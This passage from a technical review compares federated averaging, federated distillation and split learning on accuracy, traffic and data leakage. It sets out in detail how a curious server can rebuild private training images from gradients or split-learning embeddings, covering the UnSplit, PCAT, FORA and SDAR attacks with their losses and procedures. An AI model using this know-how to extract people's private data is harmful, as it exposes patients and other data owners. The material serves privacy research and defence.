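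The same problem is more serious in the FedGEMS results. The average accuracy of 16 clients on CIFAR-10 rose from 41.57 to 81.86 per cent, but half of the dataset was public and labelled. The server's model reached 84.03 per cent by training on that half alone, and 88.08 per cent with collaboration. The clients' private data therefore added about four points to the server's model, and much of the clients' own improvement must have come from the public labels. An operator with that much labelled public data should first check how well an ordinary model trained on it performs.

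How does this compare with sharing weights? Chang and colleagues tested Cronus with honest clients on four datasets:

| Dataset | Local training | Cronus | Federated averaging | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 87.5 | 91.1 | 95.9 | 96.4 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 92.8 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 97.9 |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 76.3 | 89.6 | 93.3 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.8 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 90.2 |

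Cronus achieved 40 to 74 per cent of the improvement that pooling would bring, while federated averaging achieved 76 to 94 per cent. Other comparisons gave mixed results. DS-FL beat federated averaging on clothing photographs (79.0 per cent to 76.3) and news headlines (72.8 to 66.8), but lost on film reviews (78.7 to 83.4). Cheng and colleagues found FedMD five points ahead of federated averaging on CIFAR-10.

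The savings in traffic are much clearer. With 100 clients, one round of DS-FL on handwritten digits transferred 4.0 megabytes in total, compared with 236.1 megabytes for federated averaging. With a larger network on the clothing photographs, federated averaging transferred 1.1 gigabytes per round, while DS-FL still transferred 4.0 megabytes. Clients must also download the public dataset once, which added 16 to 130 megabytes in these tests.

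### Random inputs in place of public data

*Distributed Subliminal Learning*, an October 2026 proposal by Fenoglio, Dominici and colleagues, doesn't need related public data. Clients exchange their models' outputs on random inputs, such as images of noise. The method builds on subliminal learning, an effect that Alex Cloud and others reported in *Nature* in 2026. They found that a model can pass on a trait to another model through outputs unrelated to that trait, particularly if the receiving model started from the same weights.

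For a classifier, a round works as follows:

1. The server sends every client the current model.
2. Each client trains it on private data.
3. Each client generates random inputs from a seed that the server can reproduce, runs its model on them and uploads only the logits.
4. The server regenerates the inputs and trains the shared model to match all the clients' logits, using KL divergence.

It seems strange that noise can carry knowledge about photographs, but there is a mathematical reason. Let δ_k be the change in client k's weights during local training and p_k the client's share in the average. For a small change δ to the shared model, the server's loss is approximately

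½ Σ p_k (δ − δ_k)ᵀ H (δ − δ_k)

where H measures how strongly the outputs on the random inputs respond to each direction of change in the weights. The loss is lowest at δ = Σ p_k δ_k, which is the update that federated averaging would compute, plus any change that the random inputs cannot detect. The approximation holds only near the shared starting point.

This also suggests a privacy problem. The argument applies even to one client, so a server could try to approximate a single client's weights by matching its logits. Fenoglio and colleagues say that the method gives no privacy guarantee.

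They tested it with 20 clients. The last two columns compare the total data uploaded:

| Dataset | Accuracy with random inputs | Accuracy with federated averaging | Reduction in uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96.83% | 97.34% | 8.9 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.31% | 66.25% | 136.3 times |
| Tiny ImageNet | 63.77% | 68.12% | 7.5 times |

Using more random inputs raised the CIFAR-10 score to 63.02 per cent, with uploads still 7 times smaller than under federated averaging. These upload figures exclude downloads, and the server still sends the full model to every client each round. In the same tests FedMD scored only 40.25 per cent on CIFAR-10, well below federated averaging, whereas Cheng and colleagues had found that FedMD scored higher. The networks, public data and settings differed, so FedMD's ranking in any one paper is weak evidence of how it will perform elsewhere.

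The kind of noise strongly affects accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with all clients using the same 65,536 random images, independent noise in each pixel gave 18 per cent accuracy and blurred noise gave 63 per cent. The network in that test was convolutional, meaning that it detects local patterns, and unblurred noise has few of them. A fully connected network did better with unblurred noise. On Tiny ImageNet, the clients trained only the last layers and fed them random embeddings instead of images.

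Fenoglio and colleagues also tested language models. Three participants each trained a copy of the same model, one to prefer cats, one pasta and one maple trees. Each participant then had its copy continue 40,000 sequences of random numbers and sent the coordinator only the continuations. A fresh copy trained on all the continuations acquired the three preferences, with an average retention of 94.56 per cent. The usual alternative, averaging the participants' adapters (small sets of added weights that hold what each copy learned), retained 87.76 per cent.

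A test on school mathematics problems was less encouraging. The base model solved 10.2 per cent of them, and ten participants' own models solved 58.9 per cent on average. Averaging the adapters gave 10.8 per cent, and random-number continuations gave 32.2 per cent. That is a striking gain from numbers unrelated to the problems, and the upload was 49 times smaller than an adapter, but the result was still much worse than a participant's own model would typically have achieved.

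The method also gives up FedMD's main attraction, since Fenoglio and colleagues tested only clients that start from the same model. Most of their tests used evenly divided data, and all clients took part in every round.

### Use by companies

Federated distillation suits drug companies because they have valuable data on similar compounds and don't want to show it to competitors. *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology*, an industry account of a hackathon, explains that merging the datasets would be the best solution but isn't feasible because of confidentiality and intellectual property.

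Sabnis and Delaunois (2025), both of the drug company UCB, announced joint research on FLuID (Federated Learning Using Information Distillation) in *Data-driven federated learning in drug discovery with knowledge distillation*. They wrote of its "potential to reshape" how companies collaborate, which is not a report of routine use.

A larger project in the same industry used a different protocol. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2023) describes MELLODDY, a European project that included ten pharmaceutical companies. Its platform trained a shared model by combining the partners' gradients under cryptographic protection. The project is evidence that competitors will train a model together, but not that they will exchange predictions to do so.

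## Comparing what weights, embeddings and logits give the server

Suppose ten clients each hold 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, as in Shi and colleagues' tests, and train the ResNet-20 that Zhu and colleagues split. The table shows what one client uploads under each protocol.

| Protocol | What the client uploads | Numbers | Size at four bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Every weight, once per round | 274,042 | 1.1 MB |
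| Split learning at level 7 | 4,096 numbers per private image, every epoch | 16,384,000 | 65.5 MB |
| Federated distillation | Ten logits for each of 5,000 public images, once per round | 50,000 | 0.2 MB |

An epoch is one pass over the client's data. The client downloads about as much as it uploads. Depending on what it sent, it receives the averaged weights, one gradient value for every number in the embeddings, or the consensus logits.

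Split learning uploads 60 times as much as federated averaging here. The difference is often larger in practice because federated clients usually train for several epochs per round. With five epochs, the factor is about 300.

Federated distillation has the smallest messages, but its clients also need the public images. A public dataset of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images is 30.7 megabytes, so distillation's total traffic doesn't fall below that of federated averaging until round 18.

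Each embedding has a third more values than the 3,072-value image it comes from. The difference is greater in bytes, because each image value takes one byte and each embedding value usually takes four. The client could send the server all 4,000 images in 12.3 megabytes, less than a fifth of what it uploads in one epoch. A large embedding can still lack information, as when the toy network replaced a negative difference with zero, but its size doesn't force the network to discard any.

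### When split learning saves traffic

Singh, Vepakomma and colleagues (2019), in *Detailed comparison of communication efficiency of split learning and federated learning*, worked out when each method sends less. Uploads and downloads together, each client transfers

- 2pq/K + β|W| numbers per epoch in split learning
- 2|W| numbers per round in federated averaging

with the same symbols as in SplitFed's cost model: p examples in total, K clients, embeddings of q numbers, and a client's share β of the network's |W| weights. The term β|W| drops out if clients don't pass on their front layers. The two methods then break even at |W| = pq/K, which is 16.4 million weights in the example. With ResNet-20, split learning saves traffic only if each client has at most 66 images, or 51 if the clients do pass on their front layers.

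More clients and larger models therefore favour split learning, while more data per client favours federated averaging. For a few hospitals with large models, Singh and colleagues found that the two methods produced roughly equal traffic, but that federated averaging produced less once the dataset grew. Their formulas leave out how many epochs or rounds each method needs. On some health datasets, *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* found that split learning converged faster, which would offset part of its extra traffic.

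Larger batches also make each exchange larger. *FedLite* (2022) describes a form of SplitFed in which clients upload both their front layers and their embeddings at every step. With 64 images in a batch, each upload contains 387,056 numbers, more than the total number of parameters in ResNet-20. *Communication-Efficient Split Learning via Adaptive Feature-Wise Compression* (2023) treats the exchange of embeddings and gradients as a major bottleneck.

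Some devices need split learning because they can't hold a whole network. *Onboard Optimization and Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a test on smart meters with 192 kilobytes of memory. ResNet-20's weights alone would take up nearly six times that much. In the test, a federated form of split learning cut memory use by 95.5 per cent and traffic by half.

### How closely each message is tied to a private example

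In split learning, the client computes each embedding from one private image. The server can link the embedding to the client that sent it, usually has the label, and receives a new embedding of the same image every epoch. If the server can invert the embedding, it can recover that patient's slide.

Weights reveal private data less directly than embeddings do, because all 4,000 images influence them at once. Logits on public data reveal it even less directly, because private information can reach them only through the trained model. For example, Munich's patients affect how Munich's model scores a slide from the public dataset.

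The size of a message limits how much it can reveal. The client's images take up 12.3 megabytes. One round of weights is about 9 per cent of that size, one round of logits is less than 2 per cent, and an epoch of embeddings is five times that size. These limits are very rough because images compress well, training lasts many rounds, and a message large enough to hold an image does not necessarily contain one.

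### Why individual weights reveal at least as much as logits

Anyone who holds a client's weights can run the model on the public images and get exactly the logits that the client would have sent. Anything a server could learn from those logits, it could also learn from the weights. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality. If D is the private data, w the weights and l the logits on fixed public images, then

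I(D; l) ≤ I(D; w)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

A server that holds a client's weights can run the model on any input, as often as it likes and without the client noticing, and can inspect the inner layers. Shao and colleagues call this white-box access. A server in federated distillation has only black-box access, so it can see a client's logits for a particular example only by adding that example to the public examples.

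The argument holds only for the weights and logits of the same model, and a client's model under FedMD is not the model it would have trained under federated averaging. It also holds only if the server sees each client's weights separately. The server can't compute any one client's logits from the average of ten clients' weights, so averaged weights may reveal less about a hospital than that hospital's own logits do.

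Embeddings and weights cannot be ranked this way, because neither determines the other. The weights give the server the front layers, but it would also need the private image to compute an embedding. Different weights can also produce the same embedding. The toy embedding (3, 1) could come from a layer that takes the sum and difference of 2 and 1, or from a layer that copies the measurements of a patient who scored 3 and 1.

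A server that sees only embeddings therefore needs another source of information about the client's layers. Its own layers provide one, because it trained them on the private embeddings. Zhu and colleagues used the server's layers and auxiliary data to train a substitute for the client's layers, and then a decoder.

### Gradient inversion

In the toy classifier, the weights leading to the "progresses" score have gradients of −0.81 and −0.27, which are the embedding's numbers, 3 and 1, multiplied by the error of −0.27. If the layer also has a bias, a learned constant added to the score, the bias's gradient is the error itself. A server that receives these gradients can divide the weights' gradients by the bias's and recover (3, 1). If the batch contains several patients, their gradients are summed, and the division gives only a mixture of their embeddings.

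For deeper networks, attackers usually search for the input instead. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, describe the standard procedure:

1. The server works out the labels from the gradient.
2. It starts with an image of random noise.
3. It computes the gradient that this image would produce.
4. It adjusts the image to bring that gradient closer to the client's, and repeats.

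In symbols, the server looks for the image x that minimises

D(∇L(x, y), g*) + λ·ω(x)

where g* is the client's gradient, D a measure of distance, and ω a penalty for images that look unnatural, with λ setting its weight.

Federated averaging makes this harder. *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes it from FedSGD, in which clients upload the gradient for a single batch. A federated averaging client with 4,000 images and batches of 64 takes 63 steps per epoch, and the server receives only their combined effect. Guo and colleagues found that taking several local steps was enough to resist this kind of search.

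They also proved a limit on the reconstruction error, with a term that grows with the square root of the batch size and of the number of values in each image. Increasing the batch from one image to 64 raises that term eightfold. However, the error is a total over the whole batch, so it would grow at the same rate even if every pixel were recovered equally well. The limit is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that larger batches and images hinder the attack, but they did make it less effective in the experiments.

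Other attacks avoid some of these obstacles but have additional requirements. Those that use an image generator need a pretrained generator, auxiliary data or a network with a particular activation function. Others need a malicious server that alters the model so that the server can calculate the inputs directly. Guo and colleagues judged the malicious-server attacks effective but easy for clients to detect.

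*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* tested how much an honest-but-curious server could do if it already knew the labels. The paper also strengthened the attack on networks that use batch normalisation, such as ResNet-20. These networks rescale values by the mean and variance of the current batch and keep running averages of both, which make up 1,568 of ResNet-20's 274,042 numbers. At each step, the new average is typically 90 per cent of the old average plus 10 per cent of the batch's value. If the server sends out a running mean of 2.0 and gets back 2.1 after one step, it can work out that the batch's mean was 3.0 and look for images that match.

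Even with these advantages, the paper judged image reconstruction improbable for modern, performance-optimised vision models, including at a batch size of one. Three object detectors resisted reconstruction under normal training, but one of them, YOLOv8-nano, became vulnerable when clients normalised with stored averages instead of the batch's own. Resistance increased as networks and training became more like those in real deployments, so the result should be less reassuring for a small network on small images, such as ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

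The conclusion also doesn't cover attackers who have learned what the private data generally looks like. GradViT, an earlier attack that relied on a pretrained network for this knowledge, reconstructed 224 by 224 images. A hospital that runs the server and has its own slides may be able to do something similar. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) also lists attacks on large batches, updates from many rounds and language models.

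The risk has already affected at least one real project, in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the local weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project did not continue. It used tables of patient data, so the reassuring results on images would not have shown whether its weights were safe to share.

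### Weights and logits under attack in the same tests

Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023), in *Breaching FedMD*, attacked both kinds of message on photographs of faces. They used ten clients and a very small network with a single convolutional layer. The attacker tried to produce portraits of 200 people in the private data. An attempt succeeded if the portrait was more similar to the average of that person's private photographs than to anyone else's average or to any average of public photographs.

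| Dataset | Success with updates under federated averaging | Success with logits under FedMD |
|---|---|---|
| LFW | 85.5% | 76.5% |
| LAG | 98.5% | 65.5% |
| FaceScrub | 95% | 70.0% |

These scores are for attacks without a prior, an initial guess at each face based on public photographs. With a strong prior, the logit attack scored 100 per cent on LFW, higher than the gradient attack. This is consistent with the ordering argument, which concerns the information available to the server rather than what a particular attack extracts. A server with the weights could have computed the logits and used the same prior. The gradient attack also had an advantage, since it required the attacker to know how many different people were in each client's data.

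Takahashi and colleagues also proved that the gradients for a network's last layer reveal at least as much about an input as the network's output does. The proof uses the division shown above to recover the last layer's input from the gradients, and the output follows from that input. But the proof compares a gradient and an output for the same private image, whereas FedMD's clients send outputs for public images. The ordering argument for weights is more relevant to an operator choosing between the two protocols.

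Shao and colleagues compared the protocols on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and very uneven data. Their attacker had to say whether an image was in the training data, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Method | Model's accuracy | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 66.81% | 65.50% |
| The same, with updates compressed to 4 bits per number | 58.82% | 57.13% |
| FedMD | 47.51% | 51.75% |

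FedMD leaked very little, but its model was much less accurate. It may have seemed private partly because the model learned less from the private data.

Scores from separate papers are much harder to compare, and ranking the protocols by them would largely reflect differences between the experiments. Zhu and colleagues measure the average squared error per pixel against an actual private image. Takahashi and colleagues count recognisable portraits, which need not match any real photograph. An error of 0.02 therefore can't be compared directly with a success rate of 76.5 per cent. The attackers also start from different positions. In Zhu and colleagues' main tests, the server has as many auxiliary images as the client has private ones.

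### Where secure aggregation works

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets a server learn the sum of the clients' messages without learning any single message. In one version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its message and the other subtracts.

Suppose Cologne, Bonn and Munich have the values 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6 for some weight. Each pair agrees on a random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Cologne and Bonn agree on 5, Cologne and Munich on 7, and Bonn and Munich on 2. Cologne sends 0.8 + 5 + 7 = 12.8, Bonn sends 0.4 − 5 + 2 = −2.6 and Munich sends 0.6 − 7 − 2 = −8.4. The random numbers cancel in the total, 1.8, so the server gets the correct average of 0.6. Real systems choose the random numbers so that each message looks completely random.

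Masking works for federated averaging because the server needs only the sum of the weights. If the hospitals have different numbers of patients, each multiplies its weights by its share of the patients before masking them. Masking also works for FedMD, which takes a plain average of the logits. It works for DS-FL too, because the server can sharpen the average afterwards. It doesn't work for Cronus or FedGEMS as designed, because their servers examine individual predictions to decide which ones to use.

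Secure aggregation also stops the server from computing one client's logits from its weights. The server can still study the averaged model, and Shao and colleagues warn that this can reveal private information too. The protection also depends on the other clients, because if Cologne and Bonn tell the server their values, it can subtract them from the total and get Munich's.

Secure aggregation can't hide individual embeddings in ordinary split learning, because the server has to process each patient's embedding separately. If the server received only the sum of a Cologne patient's embedding and a Bonn patient's, that sum would represent neither patient and have no matching label. Secure aggregation can protect the front layers that SplitFed's clients average, but the main server still receives every embedding.

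Zhu and colleagues considered using homomorphic encryption so that the server could work on encrypted embeddings, but found the overhead too high for deep networks. Homomorphic encryption handles additions and multiplications but can only approximate the other operations that many layers use. They also considered secure multi-party computation, in which the parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. They knew of no earlier work that had used it to make split learning more private, and expected its overhead to defeat the purpose of handing work to the server.

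### Who has a working model at the end

| Protocol | What the server holds | What each client holds |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | The complete shared model | The complete shared model |
| Basic split learning | The later layers | The front layers |
| U-shaped split learning | The middle layers | The first and last layers |
| FedMD and Cronus | No model | Its own complete model |
| DS-FL | A complete model, if it trains one | Its own complete model |
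| FedGEMS | A larger complete model | Its own complete model |

A hospital can keep using its model after leaving a federated averaging or distillation project, but after leaving a split learning project it still needs the server's layers to run the model. The contract should therefore cover what happens to those layers.

The table shows what the protocols give each party, but a server can sometimes get more. Zhu and colleagues trained substitute layers that work with the server's own layers, which gives the server a complete classifier without the client's help. FedMD's server can also train a model if the public data is labelled. Takahashi and colleagues added a server model to FedMD for their attack, which compares that model's confidence with that of the clients' models.

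## Testing whether a server can rebuild inputs from embeddings

An honest-but-curious server can store every embedding it receives and try to turn each one back into an image. It returns correct gradients throughout, so training proceeds normally and the clients have nothing to notice. (Feature-space hijacking, in which a malicious server alters the gradients, is a different attack that clients can sometimes detect.)

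### Why the server needs a stand-in

Because the client chooses the inputs in split learning, the server can't invert the client's layers in the usual way, by querying them with known images and training a decoder on the results. These layers also change after every batch, so Zhu and colleagues consider training harder to attack than split inference, in which a client sends embeddings from a trained network to get predictions.

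Searching for the input, as in gradient inversion, runs into the same obstacle. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, write this search as finding the image x̂ that minimises

L(f(x̂), z) + λ·R(x̂)

where L measures distance and R penalises unnatural images. The server has the embedding z but not the client's layers f.

The main attacks therefore build a stand-in for f, written f̃ below. A stand-in can produce the right embedding from the wrong measurements. For example, a layer that copies its inputs can also output the toy classifier's (3, 1). The attacks differ mainly in how they rule out such stand-ins.

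A server that obtains the front layers doesn't need a stand-in for them. This can happen, for example, when the hospital that runs the server also takes turns as a client.

### Searching for the image and the stand-in together

Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *UnSplit*, assumed that the server knows the design of the client's layers but has no similar data. This is realistic if, for example, a researcher designs the network and runs the server for several hospitals. The attack works on one embedding at a time:

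1. The server creates a stand-in with random weights and a first guess at the image.
2. It adjusts the image so that the stand-in's output moves closer to the embedding, with a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels.
3. It holds the image fixed and adjusts the stand-in's weights for the same purpose.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the result stops improving.

Each image took between one and five minutes on a personal computer.

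The usual measure is the mean squared error per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1. On handwritten digits, Erdoğan and colleagues got an error of 0.048 when the client ran one layer and 0.124 when it ran four. An entirely black image would have a lower error than the four-layer reconstructions, about 0.11, because most of each image is black background. Those reconstructions may still have been useful, since a digit with the right outline but the wrong brightness can also have a high error. With one client layer, the stand-in joined to the server's layers classified 97.45 per cent of test digits correctly, compared with 98 per cent for the real model.

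The search fails on larger networks because too many combinations of image and stand-in produce the right embedding. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, Zhu and colleagues measured errors of 0.066 to 0.068 at every cut they tried, slightly worse than the error of about 0.064 that a plain grey picture would give.

### Training the stand-in against the server's own layers

*PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023) uses the server's own layers, g. These layers have learned to make predictions from the client's embeddings, so a good stand-in for the client's layers should produce embeddings that g can also make accurate predictions from.

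Suppose the server in the toy example has its own record of a patient with measurements 2 and 1 whose cancer progressed. The correct front layer turns these into (3, 1), for a loss of 0.31. The copying layer gives (2, 1), which g turns into two equal logits, for a loss of 0.69. Training to reduce the loss therefore moves the stand-in away from copying.

In each step, the server runs its own labelled images through the stand-in f̃ and then g, and updates f̃ but not g. It also trains a decoder to turn f̃'s embeddings back into the server's images, and then applies it to the client's embeddings. The server can do this without access to the design of the client's layers. The server could wait until training ends, but Gao and Zhang found that a stand-in learns more from the series of intermediate versions of g than from the final one.

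With two client layers and a dataset 1 to 5 per cent the size of the private one, the stolen model's accuracy was 1.09 percentage points below the real model's on handwritten digits and 4.78 points below on CIFAR-10. UnSplit's gaps were 34.70 and 48.88 points, respectively.

However, a stand-in can classify well without producing the same embeddings as the client. Zhu and colleagues tested a simple attack of this kind with the cut at level 7. Its decoder rebuilt the server's own images accurately but failed on the client's, because the stand-in had overfitted to the server's data.

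Papers also disagree about what data PCAT needs. Gao and Zhang say the server can collect it from public sources. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) objects that the attack requires some of the client's private data, which would make it much less realistic. The training step above doesn't require private images, although they would make the attack easier.

### Comparing collections of embeddings

The attack in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, called FORA, compares the stand-in's embeddings with the client's, without using the server's layers. Because the server doesn't have the client's images, it compares the two collections of embeddings as a whole rather than image by image.

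The toy example shows why this helps. If all measurements are positive, the difference between two of them cannot exceed their sum, so the second number in a real embedding is never larger than the first. A stand-in that copies its inputs would break this pattern whenever a patient's second measurement was larger than the first.

FORA compares the collections in two ways. A discriminator, which is a network that tries to tell the client's embeddings from the stand-in's, trains alongside the stand-in, which tries to fool it. The other comparison is the maximum mean discrepancy,

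‖ mean of φ(f̃(x′)) − mean of φ(f(x)) ‖

where x′ are the server's public images, x are the private ones and φ is a transformation built from several kernel functions. It is small when the collections have similar distributions. Once the stand-in is good enough, the server trains a decoder on it as in PCAT. The public images don't need labels, and the attack works equally well on U-shaped split learning because it uses only the embeddings.

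The tests used 5,000 images from CINIC-10, another set of small photographs, to attack a network training on CIFAR-10. They used 10,000 portraits from one collection, FFHQ, to attack a network training on another, CelebA. The scores below are for structural similarity, where 1 means an identical image:

| Cut | CIFAR-10, PCAT | CIFAR-10, FORA | CelebA, PCAT | CelebA, FORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 0.853 | 0.926 | 0.333 | 0.485 |
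| 2 | 0.642 | 0.830 | 0.316 | 0.476 |
| 3 | 0.291 | 0.622 | 0.164 | 0.191 |
| 4 (latest) | 0.121 | 0.030 | 0.092 | 0.192 |

FORA did better than PCAT in almost all of these tests, even though PCAT had 5 or 10 per cent of the private images. The risk can also change sharply from one cut to the next, so an operator can infer little about one cut from testing its neighbour. FORA's score fell sharply between the third and fourth cuts on CIFAR-10, and between the second and third on faces.

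### SDAR: a simulator, a decoder and two discriminators

Zhu and colleagues combined both ideas in an attack called SDAR. The server trains four networks of its own:

- The simulator f̃ is the stand-in for the client's layers.
- The decoder f̃⁻¹ turns embeddings into images.
- The discriminator d₁ tries to tell the client's embeddings from the simulator's.
- The discriminator d₂ tries to tell the server's real images from images decoded from the client's embeddings.

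After each ordinary training step, the server takes a batch of its own images x′ with labels y′ and updates the four networks to reduce these losses:

| Network | Loss |
|---|---|
| d₁ | BCE(d₁(f̃(x′)), 0) + BCE(d₁(z), 1) |
| f̃ | ℓ(g(f̃(x′)), y′) + λ₁ · BCE(d₁(f̃(x′)), 1) |
| d₂ | BCE(d₂(f̃⁻¹(z)), 0) + BCE(d₂(x′), 1) |
| f̃⁻¹ | MSE(x′, f̃⁻¹(f̃(x′))) + λ₂ · BCE(d₂(f̃⁻¹(z)), 1) |

Here z is the client's embedding, ℓ is the classification loss, MSE is the mean squared error and BCE is binary cross-entropy. If a discriminator gives probability p that something is real, BCE(p, 1) is −ln p and BCE(p, 0) is −ln(1 − p).

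The first term of the simulator's loss comes from PCAT, and the second rewards the simulator for fooling d₁. The first term of the decoder's loss trains it on images the server knows, and the second applies it to private embeddings. The server can't compare those results with the originals, but it can push the decoder to produce images that look real.

The second terms have small weights (λ₁ = 0.02 and λ₂ = 0.00001 in basic split learning). When d₁ can only guess, it outputs 0.5, so the simulator's second term is 0.02 × 0.69, or about 0.014, which is too small to outweigh the classification loss.

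In basic split learning the server also has the private labels, so it gives the decoder and both discriminators the class of each image as an extra input.

In U-shaped split learning, the server has neither the labels nor the last layers, h. It trains a second simulator, h̃, to replace h, using the predictions h̃(g(f̃(x′))) for its own images. h̃ can easily memorise those images, so the server replaces each image's label with a random class with probability p. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, p is 0.2. Since one random choice in ten is the right class, 18 per cent of the labels are wrong, which makes memorising them less useful.

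The server can then guess a private label by computing h̃(g(z)). These guesses were right about 98 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 at every cut, about 74 per cent on CIFAR-100, and about 40 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Without label flipping, accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped sharply, to nearly zero in the worst case. Image reconstruction at level 7 had an error of 0.0247, only slightly worse than in basic split learning.

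The U-shaped results may slightly overstate how well a real server could do. Zhu and colleagues tried several values of λ₁ and p for each dataset and kept the best. A real server could also rerun the attack on stored embeddings, but its operator wouldn't have the private images to compare against and would have to judge by eye which run had worked.

### What the errors mean

In the main tests, the server's images come from the same dataset as the client's. These are the mean squared errors on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, from the corrected version of the paper:

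| Split level | Numbers per embedding | UnSplit | PCAT | SDAR | SDAR's typical error per pixel, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8,192 | 0.0667 | 0.0237 | 0.0084 | 23 |
| 5 | 8,192 | 0.0673 | 0.0337 | 0.0118 | 28 |
| 6 | 8,192 | 0.0679 | 0.0382 | 0.0140 | 30 |
| 7 | 4,096 | 0.0663 | 0.0568 | 0.0212 | 37 |

The last column is the square root of the error on the usual brightness scale. A plain grey picture is off by about 65 and PCAT at level 7 by 61, so PCAT recovers very little. SDAR's squared error is about a third of the grey picture's. Images with that much error usually have soft edges and slightly wrong colours, but the main object is still recognisable. Zhu and colleagues describe their reconstructions at level 7 as visibly good, although the examples they printed were the best of five attempts.

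An average error also doesn't show which parts of an image were reconstructed accurately. Two reconstructions of a skin photograph could have the same error even if one gets only the healthy skin right and the other gets only the lesion right. *LightSplit* (2026) addresses one form of this problem by computing the error only over pixels brighter than 0.1 in the original, so that a black background can't dominate the score.

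Could the gap between SDAR and PCAT come from a poor copy of PCAT? Zhu and colleagues had to write their own version because the original code wasn't public. But removing parts of SDAR gives a similar picture:

| Version of SDAR, at level 7 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.0212 |
| Without labels as extra inputs | 0.0229 |
| Without d₂ | 0.0234 |
| Without d₁ | 0.0579 |
| Without d₁ or d₂ | 0.0607 |

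Without its discriminators, SDAR is close to PCAT in design and performs about as badly. Nearly all of the improvement from the discriminators comes from d₁, which compares embeddings. Making the decoded images look realistic adds little.

The attack also takes little compute. One SDAR training step took 0.174 seconds on half of an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 0.132 seconds for PCAT. At that speed, SDAR's full run of 20,000 steps takes just under an hour, while UnSplit took nearly two hours to attack a single batch.

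### Depth and width

Moving the cut from level 4 to level 7 makes SDAR's error two and a half times larger. Some of this increase may come from a smaller embedding rather than a deeper cut, because the embedding halves in size at level 7.

Giving the client even more layers doesn't stop the attack. Zhu and colleagues tried levels 8 and 9, and the error was still falling when training ended. At level 9 the server runs only the output layer, so there is little reason to use one. Erdoğan and colleagues had earlier concluded from a weaker attack that more client layers increase security but don't guarantee it.

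The design of the layers also affects how well a server can rebuild inputs. ResNet-20 has shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, which helps preserve detail. PlainNet-20, a similar network without the shortcuts, had an error of 0.0350 at level 7.

Zhu and colleagues halved and doubled the number of filters in every layer and found that wider networks are easier to attack. The effect was weaker for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, possibly because the standard embedding already keeps enough information about such small images.

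Gao and Zhang tested PCAT on a network with up to 512 filters in a layer and at most four convolutional layers on the client. ResNet-20 has at most 64 filters in a layer, and at level 7 the client runs 15 layers. Early successes on wide, shallow networks may therefore overstate the risk for a narrow one, and failures on ResNet-20 don't show that a wide network is safe.

### Small images and matching data

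SDAR needs few auxiliary images. With an auxiliary set only 5 per cent the size of the private set, its error at level 7 was 0.0297, about half PCAT's error with a full-sized set. FORA still recovered outlines and most details on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 public images, 2 per cent of the size of the private set.

The kind of auxiliary data matters more. When Zhu and colleagues removed 10 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes from the server's images, the error rose from 0.0220 to 0.0329. SDAR also can't use classes that are absent from the private data, so it couldn't use CIFAR-100 to attack CIFAR-10. FORA doesn't need matching classes. With no animal pictures in the server's data, it still scored 0.768 for structural similarity on CIFAR-10 at the second cut, compared with 0.830 normally. But it was sensitive to the source of its portraits, scoring 0.777 at the same cut with other CelebA portraits and only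 0.476 with portraits from FFHQ, which are framed and aligned differently.

Medical images may be more like the portraits. A stand-in model trained on Cologne's slides might fail on Munich's, as Cologne's classifier did. But a server operator who knows how Munich prepares its tissue could look for training slides prepared the same way.

Differences between clients also make the attack somewhat harder. When Zhu and colleagues divided Tiny ImageNet among ten clients with 20 classes each, SDAR's error rose from 0.0300 to 0.0419, though they still considered the reconstructed images acceptable. The server knows which client sent each batch, so it could collect separate auxiliary data for each client.

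CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, and a histology slide can be thousands of times wider. The largest images tested were 96 pixels wide, and SDAR's error on them at level 7 was 0.0340. But image size may matter less than how much the network compresses the image. ResNet-20's embedding at level 7 has a third more numbers than the image, whatever the image's size. ResNet-18 was designed for images of 224 by 224 pixels, which contain 150,528 numbers. Its embedding has 200,704 numbers after the first of its four stages, 50,176 after the third and 25,088 after the last. A late cut in such a network discards information that the embeddings at every cut in the ResNet-20 tests were large enough to keep.

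SDAR nearly failed when it faced several obstacles at once. On Tiny ImageNet with PlainNet-20 and few auxiliary images, its error was 0.0650, not far below the 0.0787 of UnSplit, which recovered nothing recognisable. The experiments used only images, so an operator can learn little from them about tables of patient or bank records. However, Khan and Michalas cite earlier work from 2020 by Abuadbba and others, which found significant information about the raw data in split learning's embeddings.

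### Attacks that use image generators

Newer attacks use general knowledge of what images look like to fill in lost detail. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* reports better reconstructions of portraits when FORA's stand-in is combined with StyleGAN, a pretrained generator. The server searches the images StyleGAN can produce for one whose embedding matches the one it received.

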